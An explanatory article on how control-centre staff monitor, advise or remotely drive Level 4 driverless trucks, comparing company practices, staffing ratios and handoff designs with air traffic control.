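# Remote human oversight of driverless truck fleets

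## What would remote operators of driverless trucks do?

Remote human oversight of driverless trucks means that people in a control centre watch, advise or sometimes steer trucks with nobody on board. Software does nearly all of the driving, and people deal with what it cannot settle, such as a police officer's hand signals or a lane that a road crew moved that morning. Since these situations should be rare, one person could in principle look after many trucks, and engineers have compared that person to an air traffic controller. "Remote operator" is the general term for anyone who does this work, but it covers very different jobs, so a claim about one may not apply to another.

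### A trip from Dallas to Houston

On a hypothetical trip, a truck leaves a depot outside Dallas at ten in the evening with a trailer of canned food for a depot in Houston. Driverless trucks already haul freight on Interstate 45, which joins the two cities, according to the business daily Financial Express.

Before the truck moves, people load it, check that it is fit for the road and switch on its automated driving system, the hardware and software that can do all the driving without a human. This definition and most of the others below come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that people in the field usually call J3016. J3016 defines driving as steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. Choosing the destination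 and departure time is a dispatcher's work, even if the same employee also helps trucks out of trouble.

A driverless truck may well need a person's help in the yard, where people walk about, other trucks reverse, and any painted lines follow that depot's own habits. Once it reaches the interstate, it should need nobody for long stretches, because the automated driving system is meant to handle ordinary driving. Financial Express, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a driverless truck that let cars merge and another that changed lanes to leave more room for a truck on the shoulder.

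The highway lies inside the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, times of day and other conditions its developers built it for. A domain can be very narrow. J3016 gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on one prescribed route and only in daylight. The truck on its way to Houston needs a domain that includes night driving.

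A truck may need remote help even within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its driving system is meant to work. SAE International's standard gives the example of a vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and needs advice because it cannot find a way around them. A truck might face this problem when a crew has shifted the lanes and the new layout does not match its map.

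If fog is thicker than the developers allowed for, or a part fails, the system has to end the trip safely by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. Depending on the failure and the place, the truck may pull off the road, drive itself back to a depot, or stop in its lane. On a literal reading, a truck stopped in a live lane of an interstate at night can count as having reached a minimal risk condition, so stopping is not necessarily a safe default. A human driver would also walk back and set out warning triangles. Since October 2026, US regulators have let carriers use beacons on the cab of a driverless truck instead.

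The ability to reach this state without human help separates Level 4 from Level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the system need only keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues the request. J3016 allows that person to be somewhere else, but someone who may have to drive one truck within seconds can hardly look after twenty others. At Level 4, by definition, the truck can stop safely without a human responding in time, which makes it conceivable for one person to oversee many trucks. The driverless trucks discussed here are Level 4.

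The truck leaves the interstate near Houston, crosses a few miles of city streets and enters another yard. It may have needed a person's help four times during the trip, or not at all.

Before a truck sets out, a planner could mark the difficult segments of its route, which are stretches where it is likely to need a human, such as a work zone, a toll plaza or a freight yard. Other problems have no fixed location. Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021), a summary of work by the psychologist Clare Mutzenich and colleagues, gives the example of a novelty trailer shaped like a dog, which a system may classify as an animal even though it is moving down the motorway faster than any animal could. It also reports that Waymo's self-driving cars handed over to a trained human 110 times in 1.45 million miles in 2019, and that 61 of these cases involved errors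 of perception, such as failing to detect an object correctly. The rate is a poor guide to trucks in 2026, since it comes from cars and is seven years old. Trucks probably face the same kinds of problems, though, and many of these could occur anywhere on a route.

### Three jobs at a closed lane

Partway between the two cities, the truck reaches a crash on the interstate. A police officer with a torch is standing in the right-hand lane, directing traffic around the wreck and partly over the shoulder. The truck stops because its system cannot identify a path with enough confidence to continue. What happens next depends on which remote job the person in the control centre holds.

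In remote monitoring, a person elsewhere watches the state of several trucks without advising or driving any of them. If a truck makes an unplanned stop, for example, the monitor checks its position and fault messages, then passes the case to a colleague while the truck remains stopped.

With remote assistance, a person gives the truck information or advice while its automated driving system keeps driving. The assistant opens the camera views, works out what the officer wants, watches where the cars ahead are going and confirms a path over the shoulder, which the system then drives. Advice can go quite far and still count as assistance, since the person never steers. In the roadworks example from J3016, the person supplies a whole new route around the obstruction. In another example, the vehicle has stopped for an object that looks too big to drive over, until a remote assistant sees that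 it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

In remote driving, a person drives the truck from another building, possibly in another city, steering, braking and accelerating in real time. According to Royal Holloway, video from the vehicle's cameras arrives over a mobile network on several monitors or in a headset, and the operator controls the vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals, or a joystick. SAE International gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed, and states that remote driving "is not driving automation".

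The jobs differ in who has to brake if the officer steps in front of the truck. The automated driving system has to brake during monitoring and assistance, but during remote driving the operator does, and they see the officer on a screen after a short delay.

(The officer, incidentally, is not a remote driver, however much he may direct the truck. J3016 deals with a close cousin of this case, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Such a person only changes the conditions to which the system responds.)

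Of the three jobs, monitoring has the least basis in the standard. J3016 lists five human roles (driver, passenger, a person ready to take over, dispatcher and remote assistant), and remote monitor is not one of them. In SAE's scheme, a Level 4 system monitors its own performance, and the human work of looking after vehicles on the road, including handling emergencies and calling in remote assistance, comes under the broad heading of fleet operations. SAE also distinguishes monitoring something from being receptive to it. For example, a person who hears a fire alarm was not necessarily monitoring it. Similarly, an operator who waits for trucks to send requests is receptive, while one who looks for trouble that no truck has reported is monitoring. Monitoring takes attention even when nothing happens, so which of the two a company means when it says its people "monitor" a fleet matters a good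 deal for staffing.

The term "teleoperation" is similarly ambiguous. Writers use it for remote driving but also more loosely, and SAE avoids it because it has no consistent definition in the literature.

One employee can do several of these jobs in one night. SAE treats the roles as separate but allows them to follow one another within a single trip. The person who noticed the stop at the crash might go on to advise the truck and, if the advice fails and the truck has the equipment for it, to drive it. A Level 4 system need not let a human take over the driving, and J3016 notes that designers may rule this out to reduce the risk of a crash. A handoff occurs each time responsibility for the truck passes between the system and a person, or between two people.

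These definitions date from April 2021, and terms for remote support were among the main additions that month, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). They are still current. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for the technically equivalent international text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists the 2021 edition as published and due for revision. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 the prevalent taxonomy of driving automation. They want it updated because the people who rely on it often find it unclear, but they concede that a clearly better replacement is hard to write.

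### The comparison with air traffic control

Nissan made an early comparison between remote operators and air traffic controllers, though for cars rather than trucks. In 2017 the company described a system in which remote staff would help self-driving cars past obstacles the cars could not handle themselves. The Drive's *Nissan Testing Human Air Traffic Controllers for Self-Driving Cars* recounts that Nissan had first likened the system to the way NASA controls rovers on other planets, and only later to air traffic control. Maarten Sierhuis, who directed Nissan's research centre, said of the remote staff that "they facilitate the flow, rather than control the vehicle remotely with a joystick". He also expected each solution to be shared with every other car through the cloud, so that the next car would not need help.

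Sierhuis was describing what SAE calls remote assistance, and he explicitly ruled out remote driving. Air traffic controllers don't take control of aircraft, but later uses of the comparison with them are less strict. Royal Holloway's summary, citing 2020 work by Hampshire and colleagues, describes a remote manager who resembles an air traffic controller and who "could also assume control of a fleet".

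Applied to freight, the traffic-controller model comes down to three claims:

1. One person serves many trucks.
2. On difficult segments, command of the truck passes to that person.
3. Operators know particular places, much as a controller knows one piece of airspace.

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Quantifying the claim that one person serves many trucks requires comparing the number of seats (workstations) staffed at a given moment with the number of trucks on the road at that moment. Comparing employees with trucks gives a different answer, because staffing one seat day and night takes several people.

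The word "command" in the list is ambiguous. If it means that a person decides and the system drives, an operator might settle what a truck should do at the crash site and soon turn to another truck. If it means that the person steers, the operator can serve only that truck until it is past the site. The first two claims are therefore in tension, because the more often command means steering, the fewer trucks each person can serve. Relying on local knowledge also limits which trucks an operator can help, since someone who knows only the Houston yards is less useful to a truck stuck in Dallas.

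The comparison is limited mainly because a controller instructs pilots who are on board the aircraft. They can judge whether an instruction is safe before following it, and they can deal with emergencies such as smoke in the cockpit. In an empty truck, the nearest thing to a pilot is the automated driving system, which has just got stuck. It can still prevent some of a remote assistant's mistakes, for instance by braking for a pedestrian on a path the assistant has approved. But if it makes the same mistake as the assistant, there is no second human on the spot to object. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the truck can stop and wait for help, though how much this is worth depends on where it stops.

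Driverless trucks were operating commercially by late 2026, but on a small scale. According to Financial Express, Aurora Innovation, one of the main developers, claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles since its commercial launch and planned to grow from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year. However, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly. RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports that Aurora lost $234 million in the third quarter on revenue of $3 million. Kodiak AI (2026), a competitor, said in September that it was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year.

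## How do truck companies use remote staff today?

Aurora, Bot Auto and Kodiak, three American developers of driverless trucks, all keep staff in a control centre. Aurora and Bot Auto do not let them steer the trucks, while Kodiak allows it at low speed. Two earlier companies, Starsky Robotics and Einride, planned for remote driving as a routine part of the job. They also published targets for the number of trucks per person, which the companies running trucks now have not done in their descriptions of these jobs.

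### Remote driving at the ends of a trip

Starsky, an American start-up, split each trip by type of road, with remote driving scheduled for the stretches before and after the highway. A remote driver in an office, using screens, a steering wheel and pedals, drove the truck from a distribution centre to the highway, where automation took over. On the highway, the driver only supervised and helped with decisions that depend on context, such as when to pass. At the exit, the driver took control again for the last stretch. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans*, published in December 2018, three trucks were running with this system.

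Starsky envisioned one driver guiding 30 to 40 trucks over an eight-hour shift, though not all at once. Each truck would get an average of 12 to 16 minutes of the driver's time, which would have to cover the streets at both ends of the trip, any help on the highway and the switch to the next truck. Slowly reversing into a loading bay could use up much of that time. The number of trucks on the road at any moment would depend on the length of the trips. If 30 to 40 trucks set out over eight hours and each drove for four, an average of 15 to 20 would be under way.

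Three trucks were too few to test such a figure, and Starsky closed in 2020. Its co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, blamed slow progress in machine learning and investors who took little interest in safety work. If he was right, the closure is weak evidence about whether the staffing plan could work.

Einride, a Swedish company, had a more basic reason to want remote driving, since its electric "pods" have no space for a driver. VentureBeat describes the company's early remote station, which had a screen and a steering wheel. The operator could watch a truck drive itself and take control by tapping a button. If another truck got into trouble, a message would flash on the screen and the operator could switch to it, or a colleague at another station could step in if the operator was busy. A person might also need to handle complicated parking, or city streets if local rules allowed automated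 driving only on highways.

Einride planned to start with two vehicles per operator and work up to ten. It based this partly on the fact that a driver may have to wait an hour or more while a truck loads or recharges, whereas a remote operator can switch to another truck. The time saved is real, but it comes from stationary trucks and shows little about how many moving trucks one person can handle.

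The one result from the road comes from trials between two warehouses in Sweden, where a human had to take over remotely in roughly 10 percent of tests, as IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People* reported in March 2019. This is a share of tests, not of driving time, and would be the same whether each takeover lasted two minutes or an hour. It therefore doesn't show whether Einride's early target of ten trucks per person was realistic. Nor does that target show how the company staffs its trucks in 2026. Åsa Tamsons of Ericsson, which supplied the mobile network for the trials, suggested a centre where staff receive alerts when trucks need help. IEEE Spectrum likened this to a cross between an air traffic control tower and the rooms where telecoms companies monitor their networks.

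Kodiak has kept remote driving but confined it to low speeds and clearly defined situations. It calls this Assisted Autonomy and uses equipment from Vay, a company that develops remote driving technology. According to the companies' joint announcement in June 2025, the remote drivers hold commercial licences, sit at a station with a steering wheel and pedals, and can see almost all the way around the truck. They help trucks leave and arrive at customers' sites, and they can step in when a police officer is directing traffic by hand. By then, Kodiak was already using the system for trucks with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of West Texas and New Mexico.

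It is less clear how much control these drivers have. Vay describes a human who controls the truck remotely, but according to Tech.co's *Kodiak And Vay Announce Self-Driving Technology Partnership*, Kodiak's technology "remains fully in control" and limits what the human can do. Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, the person steers while the software blocks any command that would lead to a collision. That arrangement would fall between SAE's remote driving and remote assistance, because the person steers but cannot overrule the software.

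Kodiak's control centre also decides when a stopped truck may move again. According to Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for police and fire crews, a truck that leaves its operational design domain pulls over and waits for instructions. Staff then help it remotely or send someone out, until it is ready to drive itself again. So the centre has to handle every such stop, even when the cause, such as thick fog, has cleared by itself.

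Kodiak has not yet run its trucks on a long highway route without a person in the cab. It plans to start driverless service between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, but on 28 September a safety observer was still riding along, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak says its trucks have been completing deliveries on the 219-mile route without the observer taking control, even on the surface streets at either end. That is encouraging, but the claim does not cover how often the control centre helped, which one would need to know to staff the service.

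Kodiak's operation in the Permian Basin is further along. It has run trucks there with nobody in the cab since December 2024, and by the end of June 2026 it had installed its system in 35 trucks belonging to Atlas Energy Solutions. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the trucks have run for more than 40,000 hours in total. Neither that report nor the announcement with Vay states how many people oversee them.

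### Advice on request

Aurora's remote staff cannot drive its trucks. Interiano (2026) describes the arrangement in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the company's reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several developers about their remote operations. The trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, a restriction meant to keep out hackers as well as staff. A session begins when a truck requests help, for instance at an unusual road closure. The remote specialist supplies context or a suggestion, and the automated driving system acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should still be able to take a safe action, such as pulling off the freeway.

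The truck may often already be stopping by the time a remote specialist looks at it. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the company's driverless launch, describes triggers that detect conditions outside the system's operational design domain. A specialist may review the situation, and the same trigger will often start a move to a minimal risk condition. A truck that stops on a wide shoulder can wait its turn for a specialist, unlike one that stops in a lane.

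Aurora has also reduced its need for remote help through its choice of routes. It planned to run at first between terminals outside dense urban areas, where it controls departures and arrivals and does the inspections itself. This removes much of the city driving that Starsky wanted remote drivers to handle. Some of the human work has moved from a desk to the terminal, where staff can walk around the truck. If Aurora delivers straight to customers' sites, as it was exploring in 2025, it will lose some of that control and may need more help from its remote staff, who cannot drive the trucks.

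One answer can also serve several trucks. When Aurora's vehicles meet something that is not on their map, such as a closed lane, the company can update the map for the whole fleet. Sierhuis hoped for the same thing at Nissan. Trucks that receive the update before they reach the same spot need not each request help.

How often Aurora's trucks request remote assistance remains unknown. Markey asked for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip and the ratio of operators to vehicles. Interiano replied that the frequency varies and gave no ratio. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance. Interiano repeated that specialists do not operate the vehicles, but he neither listed any incidents nor denied that there were any.

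The letter gives more detail about working hours, which allows a rough estimate of staffing. Specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, for an average of three and a half shifts a week. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 14 shifts a week, so each seat needs at least four employees. Covering holidays and illness would take more staff, as would covering breaks, because Aurora tells specialists to leave their workstations entirely when they rest. If one seat could serve ten trucks, which is Einride's old target and not a figure from Aurora, the company would still need about four employees for every ten trucks running day and night.

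Aurora's remote staff need an ordinary driving licence and a clean record, though the company has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers for the job. Kodiak's remote drivers all need commercial licences. The difference makes sense if only Kodiak's staff ever steer the trucks. It could also affect costs, since a company that needs commercial drivers in its control centre hires from the same pool of workers as ordinary trucking firms.

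Bot Auto, which operates in Texas, also uses the term "remote assistants", but for a job that sounds closer to an emergency dispatcher's. In August 2026 The Trucker reported that the company had promised to employ only people based in the United States for the job. The assistants watch operations from what Bot Auto calls mission control and tell police and fire crews about a truck's condition, cargo and route. They can switch on the hazard lights and help shut the truck down if an officer asks, but they don't drive it. In SAE's terms, most of this is fleet operations, with some monitoring. None of the examples involves an assistant advising a truck on which path to take.

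That may be because remote advice is less useful once a Bot Auto truck has stopped. According to Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a truck that reaches a minimal risk condition turns itself off, ends its trip and does not restart. The company then coordinates a recovery. This cautious rule prevents anyone in an office from sending a faulty truck back into traffic by mistake, which could in principle happen under Kodiak's procedure. However, a crew may have to drive out to fetch a truck when a remote assistant might have solved the problem in two minutes.

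The same plan has trucks enter a minimal risk condition when they detect an emergency vehicle. Read literally, this rule would end a truck's trip whenever an ambulance needed to pass. Bot Auto presumably has in mind an officer who wants the truck to stop, but the example shows how much the demand for human help depends on such rules, however well the software drives.

### Mines and convoys

Mining companies have long run driverless haul trucks from control rooms, sometimes far from the mine. Rio Tinto, for example, oversees trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from a centre in Perth. This is probably the closest that trucks get to air traffic control, because the staff manage traffic within a bounded space. But the mining company owns that space, decides who may enter and which roads are open, and usually has people on site who can drive out to a stopped truck. Nobody has that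 kind of control over a public highway such as Interstate 45, so even a very high number of trucks per controller in a mine would be poor evidence of how many one person could manage there.

Chinese developers have instead tried putting the human on the road, driving a lead truck that driverless trucks follow. The ratio of trucks to drivers is the number of trucks in the convoy. The driver meets each lane closure before the followers do, can see a police officer without a camera, and can walk back to a truck with a flat tyre.

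A convoy is less flexible than trucks travelling separately, because all its trucks must go the same way at the same time. The driver cannot help a truck on another road, and if a follower breaks down, the driver must either hold up the rest or leave that truck behind. A convoy needs fewer drivers and does not need a control centre to solve every problem, but it ties the trucks together, which is roughly what the traffic-controller model is meant to avoid.

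### When a truck breaks down with nobody aboard

A remote operator can do very little about a burst tyre. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions*, a commentary written from the point of view of professional drivers, describes a hypothetical case on an interstate at two in the morning. The truck pulls onto the shoulder and turns on its hazard lights, and an operator looks through the cameras and sends a support vehicle from the nearest terminal. The vehicle takes 45 minutes to arrive, an illustrative figure but a plausible one for a long rural highway. The work a driver would have done has to wait or be done by someone else.

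The first job is to warn other traffic. Under the general federal rule, as Land Line quotes it, the driver must place one warning device about 100 feet from the truck in the direction of approaching traffic and another about the same distance in the opposite direction. Divided highways have their own spacing. Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to accept flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, calling the request "broad", and the dispute went to court.

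The agency changed course the following year, when FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) allowed Aurora to use cab-mounted beacons from 10 October 2025. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could join if they notified the agency and met the same conditions. The waiver ran for three months, and the agency would reissue it unless it found a breach or a safety problem. The beacons must be amber, have backup power and flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. They must come on as soon as possible after the truck stops on the road or shoulder, and within ten minutes, then keep flashing until the truck moves or someone recovers it.

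Beacons can start at once, and nobody has to walk along an interstate in the dark to set them up. But they are mounted on the cab, at the far end of the trailer from traffic coming up behind. A triangle stands well back from the truck, so approaching drivers pass it before they reach the truck. FMCSA requires companies to report crashes that happen while the beacons are on, which should eventually show whether the beacons' position matters.

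The waiver also requires companies to report the miles driven and how often the beacons came on, for how long, on what type of road and why. These figures would give a fair picture of how often driverless trucks get stuck and how long they wait for help. But companies can ask the agency to keep the figures confidential, so outsiders may never see them.

Police and firefighters will sometimes reach a stopped truck before anyone from the company does, and then do part of the job a driver would have done. *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026), from Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, lists the steps for responders to follow when the company has no support staff at the scene. They should call Torc, take wheel chocks from a compartment by the driver's door and put them under the wheels. The same compartment holds warning devices for use if needed. Responders should then press a yellow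 button on top of the dashboard to disable the automated driving system.

Kodiak leaves less to the responders. Its control centre sends a team to a disabled truck, arranges a tow and informs the police if the truck is a hazard. Responders are supposed to phone the centre when they arrive and again when they finish, so that staff can release the truck. Staff can also tell an officer where to find the truck's papers, and when and by whom it was last inspected. All of this takes up an operator's time, even though it involves neither driving nor advising the truck. A staffing estimate that counts only requests from the software will therefore be too low.

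Somebody also has to notice a fault before it causes a breakdown. Aurora inspects its trucks at the terminal before and after each trip. FreightWaves objects that a good driver keeps inspecting during the trip, and hears a tyre losing pressure, feels a brake pulling to one side or smells a wire starting to burn before any sensor reports it. FreightWaves gives no measurements, and a careful inspection with good sensors might catch some faults that drivers miss. The article also raises the problem of dirt on the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, when no one is in the cab to notice the picture getting worse. Aurora says its system detects a dirty sensor, cleans it with air and washer fluid, and pulls over if that fails. This at least partly addresses the problem of dirt, but a driver's ability to smell a burning wire is harder to replace.

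Repairs need people on site in any case. FreightWaves points out that specialised technicians must regularly test backup brakes, steering and power supplies, and that the workshops for this do not yet exist along most of the routes where these trucks would run. Ratios of control-room seats to trucks leave out these technicians and the crews in support vehicles. A company could therefore improve its ratio by having trucks stop sooner when they hit a problem and sending out more tow trucks.

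### Which designs resemble air traffic control?

| Company | What the remote person may do | What starts an intervention | Trucks per person | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky (2018 plan) | Drive off the highway, supervise on it | Entering or leaving the highway; hard decisions | 30–40 per eight-hour shift, as an aim | Three trucks in 2018; closed in 2020 | Axios |
| Einride (early plan) | Watch and drive | An alert, local rules or difficult parking | Two at first, ten planned | Remote takeover in about 10% of tests | VentureBeat, IEEE Spectrum |
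| Kodiak | Drive at low speed, within limits set by the software | Customer sites, hand signals | No figure | Nobody aboard in the Permian Basin; observer still aboard on Dallas–Houston in September 2026 | Vay, Heavy Duty Trucking |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | A request from the truck | No figure | Driverless freight between Dallas and Houston | Interiano, FreightWaves |
| Bot Auto | Watch, speak with police, switch on hazard lights, help shut down | An incident or an officer's call | No figure | A truck that reaches a minimal risk condition does not restart | The Trucker, Bot Auto |

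Aurora's approach to command is the closest to the traffic-controller model because its specialists advise and never drive. But a controller follows every aircraft in a sector and gives instructions without being asked, while Aurora describes its specialists as responding to requests. Bot Auto's staff do keep watch, but they seem to have little say in where a truck goes. Einride's early plan included the alerts and the ten trucks per person, but its operators would have taken over the driving.

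Starsky's and Kodiak's drivers are more like harbour pilots, who guide a ship through the difficult water near a port and leave the open sea to its crew. But harbour pilots know their own port extremely well, and none of these companies describes assigning each operator to one place.

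## How would command pass to a remote operator on a difficult stretch of road?

A remote operator could take over at difficult segments already marked on the truck's route, such as a toll plaza or a long work zone, at a known place and an agreed time, much as a harbour pilot boards a ship. Crash scenes and police hand signals aren't scheduled, and they need a different handoff, mostly because the operator may have only seconds of notice, whereas a planned handoff can allow hours.

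### Appointments and calls

Suppose the planner for a trip from Dallas to Houston knows of a work zone 150 miles from the depot. A truck that leaves at 10 p.m. and averages 60 mph will get there at 12:30 a.m., so the control centre can book an operator for that time. The operator can study the lane layout beforehand and open the camera views a few minutes early. If a crash near Dallas delays the truck by 40 minutes, the centre postpones the booking.

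Booking an operator in advance wastes some of their time, because the truck may get through without help. Only prompting someone to pay attention would take less time. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a study of control centres for the research organisation MITRE, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) suggest building a database of the places where vehicles often run into trouble, so that staff can watch a vehicle more closely as it approaches one. Parts of the study apply only to passenger vehicles, but this idea may suit trucks even better, since a truck on a fixed route passes the same junctions every night.

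In other situations, the truck contacts the control centre for help. Aurora says its trucks request guidance when they encounter, for example, a crash scene or an emergency vehicle blocking a lane. Kartik Tiwari, a co-founder of Starsky, described another case in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Teleoperations Will Keep Humans in the AV Loop*. A truck comes upon an unexpected construction site and could wait, go ahead slowly in its lane or move to another. The operator looks at the scene and presses a button, and the truck changes lanes.

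A handover to a remote operator at a construction site can evidently be either scheduled in advance or requested during the trip, depending on what the planner knew. Better information about roadworks would therefore allow planners to schedule some of the handovers that would otherwise be requested during the trip.

### One handoff from start to finish

Suppose a truck is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) when its sensors detect something dark lying across the lane 300 metres ahead. It might be a strip of tyre that the truck could safely straddle, or it might be steel. The truck will reach it in about ten seconds.

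The automated driving system must first detect that it will need help. According to Rudin and colleagues, developers have so far described remote assistance as beginning and ending with the vehicle stopped. That works for a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked van. But a truck that stops in an interstate lane to get help with a strip of tyre on the road may create a worse hazard than the tyre, so it needs to request help while moving.

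Rudin and colleagues propose a "soft stop" for difficult stretches of road. The vehicle slows gradually while the operator studies the scene, and if no command arrives within a safe time, it pulls over and prompts the operator again. By a rough calculation, a truck braking firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 140 metres to stop. If it holds its speed, it must start braking after five and a half seconds. If it slows gently from the outset, at 1 metre per second squared, it can delay firm braking for about ten seconds. This nearly doubles the time the operator has to respond, though ten seconds is still not long, and a wet road would shorten it.

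Next, the truck sends its request, which should include the camera views, the reason for the request and the time left. Rudin and colleagues want the essentials in a single window with a clear statement of the problem. They point to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, where alerts scattered around the cockpit added to the crews' workload. If the connection is down and the request never arrives, the truck has to pull over, as it would whenever it gets no answer.

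The control centre then picks an operator. It can assign each operator a fixed set of trucks, or put all requests in a queue for the next person who is free. An assigned operator may already know that the truck is heavily loaded and running late, but might be busy with another of their trucks. With a queue, someone probably answers sooner, but without knowing anything about the truck beforehand. Rudin and colleagues also describe a mixture, in which a small team shares a set of trucks and a single queue for their requests. Appointments seem to suit assigned operators, while calls seem to suit a queue. If nobody is free, the truck continues its soft stop.

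The operator must now work out what is happening and accept the case. People need time to regain awareness of a scene, so accepting before then gives little assurance that the operator is ready. If the first operator doesn't accept, the centre can offer the case to another, but the truck's own countdown should keep running. Otherwise, two operators who each assume that the other has the case could leave the truck heading for the object. Aurora's fallback, in which the truck makes a safe manoeuvre if nobody responds, meets this requirement if the truck has somewhere safe to go.

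The software still has to check the operator's advice. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, told Senator Markey in March 2026 that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion if road conditions call for it. Delay matters more at highway speed. A suggestion to move to the left lane may be good at 200 metres but bad by 50 because a car has pulled alongside. A sensible design would give each suggestion an expiry time, after which the truck discards it and continues to slow down.

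Finally, command returns to the truck. An operator who has only given advice has little to hand back, but might watch until the truck has passed the object. If the operator has been driving, the automated driving system must first confirm that it has established its location, its path is clear and it is back within its operational design domain. If it can't, the operator has to keep driving or bring the truck to a safe stop. Rudin and colleagues want an unambiguous signal showing when the automated system is in control, when it can take guidance, and whether it is following that guidance or cannot do so safely. Without this signal, the operator and the software could each leave the braking to the other.

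### Answering, approving and driving

How much responsibility passes to the operator depends on what the truck needs. In the table, "approve a path" means the truck proposes a path and the operator accepts it. Rudin and colleagues distinguish this from "input", where the operator draws the path. Input takes more work and gives the operator more chances to make a mistake, but the automated driving system still has to follow the path safely.

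| Step | Answer a question | Approve a path | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Images of an object the system cannot classify | One or more possible paths | A request for someone to take over |
| What the operator must understand | The object | The path and any traffic near it | The whole scene, and how the truck handles |
| What passes to the operator | One judgement | One decision | Steering, braking and accelerating |
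| If no operator is ready | The truck slows, then pulls over | The truck waits if already stopped, or pulls over | The truck stops, or stays where it is |
| How it ends | The system uses the answer or rejects it | The system follows the path or reports that it cannot | The system confirms that it is ready, and the operator lets go |

A person takes responsibility for driving only in the last column. A handoff to a remote driver at 65 mph would have to be nearly perfect, because the truck travels 29 metres in each second that no one is in control. A handoff is much easier when the truck has stopped or is moving slowly through a yard. Remote driving is therefore better suited to planned handoffs than to unplanned requests for help. Kodiak's use of it at low speed, largely at customers' sites, is consistent with this.

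Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are working on a form of remote control between driving and advising. David Noyce, who leads the project, describes a truck that drives itself until it needs a person to take the joystick. But in WPR's *Remote drivers could someday help self-driving semi-trucks*, his colleague Tony McDonald says the software would translate half a second of human control into a couple of seconds of driving, so a small steering correction would become a longer pattern of steering. This could make a short delay less harmful, but it could also magnify a mistake. The operator would need to know that a small movement of the hand commits the truck to about 60 metres of road.

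### How air traffic controllers hand over an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control in the United States, has a handbook that sets out how one controller passes an aircraft to another. Its *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* requires the sending controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft enters the receiver's airspace. The sender identifies the aircraft and gives its position, its altitude and anything else the receiver needs but may not have on screen, such as a speed restriction. The receiver must check that the target on the display is the right aircraft and set any conditions it must meet to enter safely before accepting the handoff. Once the handoff begins, the sender may not change the aircraft's route, altitude or speed without the receiver's spoken approval.

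An air traffic controller handing off an aircraft stays responsible for it until the receiving controller accepts, and often for some time afterwards, because acceptance alone does not transfer control. Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, control passes at an agreed place, time or altitude. If a written agreement allows it, control can instead pass once the handoff is complete and the pilot has switched to the receiver's radio frequency. In either case, the sender must first remove any conflict with other aircraft they are responsible for separating.

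For a handover planned in advance, the boundary could be the last exit or wide shoulder before the work zone, and a truck that had no operator by then would stop there. The operator could accept the handover two miles ahead and take charge at a marked point, which would leave time to prepare and keep it clear who is responsible until then. Checking the truck's identity also matters, because a company may have two identical trucks half a mile apart, and an operator who approves a path for the wrong one could do real harm.

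The FAA also lets a controller answer a request with "unable" or "stand by". Operators should have the same two replies, because a quick refusal gives the centre time to try someone else. Silence should not count as consent. Under the FAA's rules for high-altitude centres, a controller who asks by computer to send an aircraft briefly through a neighbour's airspace and gets no reply must ask again by voice.

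Air traffic controllers must resolve a conflict before handing off an aircraft, but this rule can't apply to a driverless truck that requests help because its software can't solve the problem. The remote operator has to take over at the most difficult moment, and the software may be unable to identify what it failed to interpret. Confusion during the handover could also leave the truck with no one in control, whereas a pilot keeps flying the aircraft even if two controllers misunderstand each other.

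Pilots also have more time to respond than remote truck operators would. Rudin and colleagues describe simulator tests of a cockpit display that warned pilots of a conflict with another aircraft six or ten minutes ahead. The pilots resolved every conflict comfortably with both settings but preferred ten minutes, partly because they could wait to see whether the other aircraft would give way. Very early warnings bring more false alarms, and late ones lead to abrupt manoeuvres. A truck at 65 mph covers nearly 11 miles in ten minutes, which is well beyond the range of its sensors, but it can get that much warning from a planner, a map or another truck.

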